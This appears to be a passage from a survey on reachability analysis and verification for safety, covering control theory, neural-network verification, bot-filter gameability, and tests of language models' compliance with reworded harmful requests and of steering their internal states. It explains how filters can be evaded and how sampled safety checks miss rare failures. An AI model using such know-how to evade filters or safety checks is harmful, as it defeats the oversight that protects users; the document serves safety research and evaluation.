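In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, engineers use reachable sets largely to prove safety. The analysis can start from failures and work backwards to the states that lead to them (Karnik and Bansal, 2025, *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*).

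Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash. If it is 50 metres away, it can still stop in time if it starts braking within the next 10 metres. Engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable the *backward reachable tube*. To prove that the car will not crash, they show that it starts outside the tube and that its controller always brakes in time to stay outside.

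Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a common method for robots, describes the tube with a value function. Let ℓ(z) be positive when state z is acceptable and zero or negative when it is a failure. If nobody intervenes, the value of a state is

V(z) = the lowest value of ℓ at any time from now on.

A system that starts at z will fail at some point if and only if V(z) ≤ 0. If a controller can intervene, V(z) is the highest such value the controller can achieve.

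The traditional method calculates V on a grid of states. With 100 points in each dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, a survey, notes that an earlier review of methods for high-dimensional systems showed examples with up to 10 dimensions. Researchers therefore also train neural networks to approximate V, and *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis (2025)* tests this on systems with up to 40 dimensions. An approximation can classify an unsafe state as safe, so it needs a further check before it counts as proof of safety.

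Another approach works forwards and encloses the reachable set in a larger one that is easier to calculate. If the larger set contains no failures, neither does the reachable set. If the larger set contains failures, the result is inconclusive.

For example, suppose a small neural network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

An output of 1.5 or more would be harmful, but the network is safe for all permitted inputs because y never exceeds 1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is zero and y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is zero and y is again at most 1. Knowing only that each h lies between 0 and 1 would not be enough to rule out harm, since that only limits y to at most 2.

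Verification tools apply similar bounds and splits to much larger networks. An annual competition compares their speed and the size of the problems they can handle. Eight teams entered in 2025, when there were 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition.

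For simpler models, methods that prove a lack of recourse can also prove safety. Kothari and colleagues' complete lists work for any model with discrete features, Lawless and colleagues' ReVer works for linear classifiers, and exact solvers work for ensembles of decision trees. If ReVer shows that a region is confined and every account in it is labeled "bot", no account there can change that label through a permitted action. As with recourse, the proof covers only the current model and the stated action set.

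### One test with opposite aims

Cheon and colleagues use the same sampling test in lending, where the failure is a refusal that the applicant cannot change, and in content moderation, where it is a verdict that a malicious user can change. In both cases, the auditor samples permitted changes at random and tests whether responsiveness is below a threshold.

| | Lending | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|
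| Failure | An applicant cannot change a refusal | A bot can change the verdict "bot" |
| One draw changes the prediction | The applicant has recourse | The bot can evade the filter |
| Few or no draws change it | The auditor flags a likely lockout | The auditor certifies the verdict as stable |
| Mistake that the test keeps rare | Flagging somebody who is responsive enough | Certifying a verdict that is too easy to change |

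In lending, the test limits false alarms but may miss people who have no recourse. In moderation, it limits false assurances, which is usually what a safety test should do.

Cheon and colleagues illustrate the second use with a hospital that wants to know whether small measurement errors could make a model wrongly predict sepsis. The hospital takes a patient without sepsis and samples variations of their measurements, changing blood pressure by up to 5 mmHg and bilirubin, a substance in the blood, by up to 10%. If the model predicts sepsis for 4 of 254 samples, the hospital can be 99% confident the true rate of such predictions is below about 4.5%. This is under the hospital's limit of 10%, so it certifies the prediction as stable.

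### Bots that can change the verdict

For their moderation study, Cheon and colleagues used data on 3,431 Twitter accounts with 20 features, such as number of tweets and account age. They called a "bot" verdict *gameable* if at least 5% of the sampled changes turned it into "human". They looked for the most accurate model in which no more than 10% of "bot" verdicts were gameable.

The table shows the results on test data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen human account as more human than a randomly chosen bot, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

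| How the model was chosen | Models that passed | Gameable according to the check | Gameable under the full rules | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Using only features that accounts cannot change | 370 of 370 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Simplified check | 687 of 901 | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Exact check | 76 of 901 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

The simplified check gave almost no protection. It found no gameable verdicts in the model it selected, although more than half of that model's verdicts were gameable. The exact check reduced the share of gameable verdicts from 60.0% to 9.9% and lowered AUC by only 0.036. Removing every feature that an account could change eliminated gaming, but the resulting model was not much better than guessing.

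The simplified check treats the possible changes as a *convex* set, in which any point halfway between two permitted changes is also permitted. The possible changes to a real account are not convex. An account that has never tweeted has a "no tweets" feature of 1 and a tweet count of 0. After ten tweets, these values are 0 and 10. The halfway point, 0.5 and 5, is impossible for a real account. The exact check keeps counts as whole numbers, switches off "no tweets" when an account starts tweeting, and raises the account's link count along with its tweet count.

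Leaving out connections like these can hide ways to game a model. Suppose a model classifies accounts as human once they have posted enough links. In the full action set, the link count changes only when the account tweets. A check that varied the number of tweets but held the link count fixed would find no way to change the classification, even though a bot could change it by tweeting.

The check is exact only under its own rules, which assume that an account cannot change its number of followers or reduce its number of tweets. In practice, bot operators can buy followers and delete tweets. Unlike loan applicants, they can also abandon their history and start again with a new account. The true share of gameable verdicts could therefore be higher than 9.9%.

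Making verdicts hard to change also affects people whom the model mistakes for bots. Suppose it labels 1,000 accounts as bots and 200 of them belong to humans. If 9.9% of the verdicts on these humans are gameable too, about 180 of them have little chance of changing the verdict through their behaviour on the platform. They need another way to challenge it, such as an appeal to a human moderator who can consider evidence that the model does not use.

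### What a sample can rule out

No sample can prove that a bot is unable to evade the filter, just as none can prove that an applicant has no recourse. Dean and colleagues prefer to analyse the model directly, because this lets them "crisply distinguish between unlikely and impossible".

The difference matters most when someone is looking for a weakness. In the bot study, a verdict does not count as gameable if only 4% of sampled changes would reverse it. But an operator who tried 50 randomly sampled changes, each from the same starting point, would have an 87% chance of reversing the verdict at least once, and one who understood the model might need only one attempt.

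### Language models

Cheon and colleagues also tested how often language models comply with harmful requests. They reworded 440 requests in 44 categories and used another model to judge whether each answer complied. The measured compliance rate changed with the wording, so a score based on one wording may not hold for another.

Their test is whether a model's overall compliance rate is below 40%. Two of the models had rates of 22.7% and 27.7% on the original wording. An overall rate can hide consistent failures. If the categories are equal in size, a model that complied with every request in ten of them and refused all the others would also have a rate of 22.7%.

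Language models usually choose words partly at random, so one refusal does not show how a model would respond to the same request next time. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured the total probability of harmful answers and found that it differed by a factor of roughly 100 among four models that had all refused in an ordinary test.

For a single prompt, a verifier can bound such a probability without sampling. *BEAVER (2025)* describes a verifier that builds a tree of possible responses, extending the most probable unfinished response first. Suppose finished responses that satisfy a rule have a total probability of 0.90, those that break it have 0.02, and unfinished responses have 0.08. The probability of breaking the rule must then be between 0.02 and 0.10. Each further step can only narrow this range. The bound is proven only for that prompt, and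 users can write any prompt.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use sampling to cover many prompts. They sort outputs into N categories and draw prompts from a chosen distribution. To be confident of seeing every category whose probability is at least p, an auditor needs at least N draws and at least

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

of them, where δ is the accepted probability of missing one. With two categories, safe and unsafe, and with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 368 draws. If none of them is unsafe, the auditor can be 95% confident that unsafe outputs have a probability below 1%. A service that produced a million outputs a day could still produce nearly 10,000 unsafe ones.

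Cheng and colleagues write that an output missing from such a sample is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. This claim is too strong, because the theorem does not cover outputs with probability below p. They also note that the guarantee does not carry over to a different distribution of prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses prompts the auditor would rarely draw.

The same method can show whether users can get the outputs they want. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a given level of formality. With five examples in the first request and five turns of conversation, two of the models could cover the full range of formality from at least 90% of starting prompts, but the third could not.

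Karnik and Bansal apply the backward approach to language models as the models generate text. They train a neural network to estimate V from the model's internal state, so that it can predict an offensive response before the offensive words appear. When the estimate falls too low, they adjust the internal state to steer the response elsewhere. Across five open models, the main version of their method made 54% to 85% of previously unsafe responses safe. The rest stayed unsafe, and a learned estimate of V proves nothing about any particular response. They also measured success with the same offensive-language classifier used to train the method, so steering could have produced responses that the classifier wrongly labeled safe.
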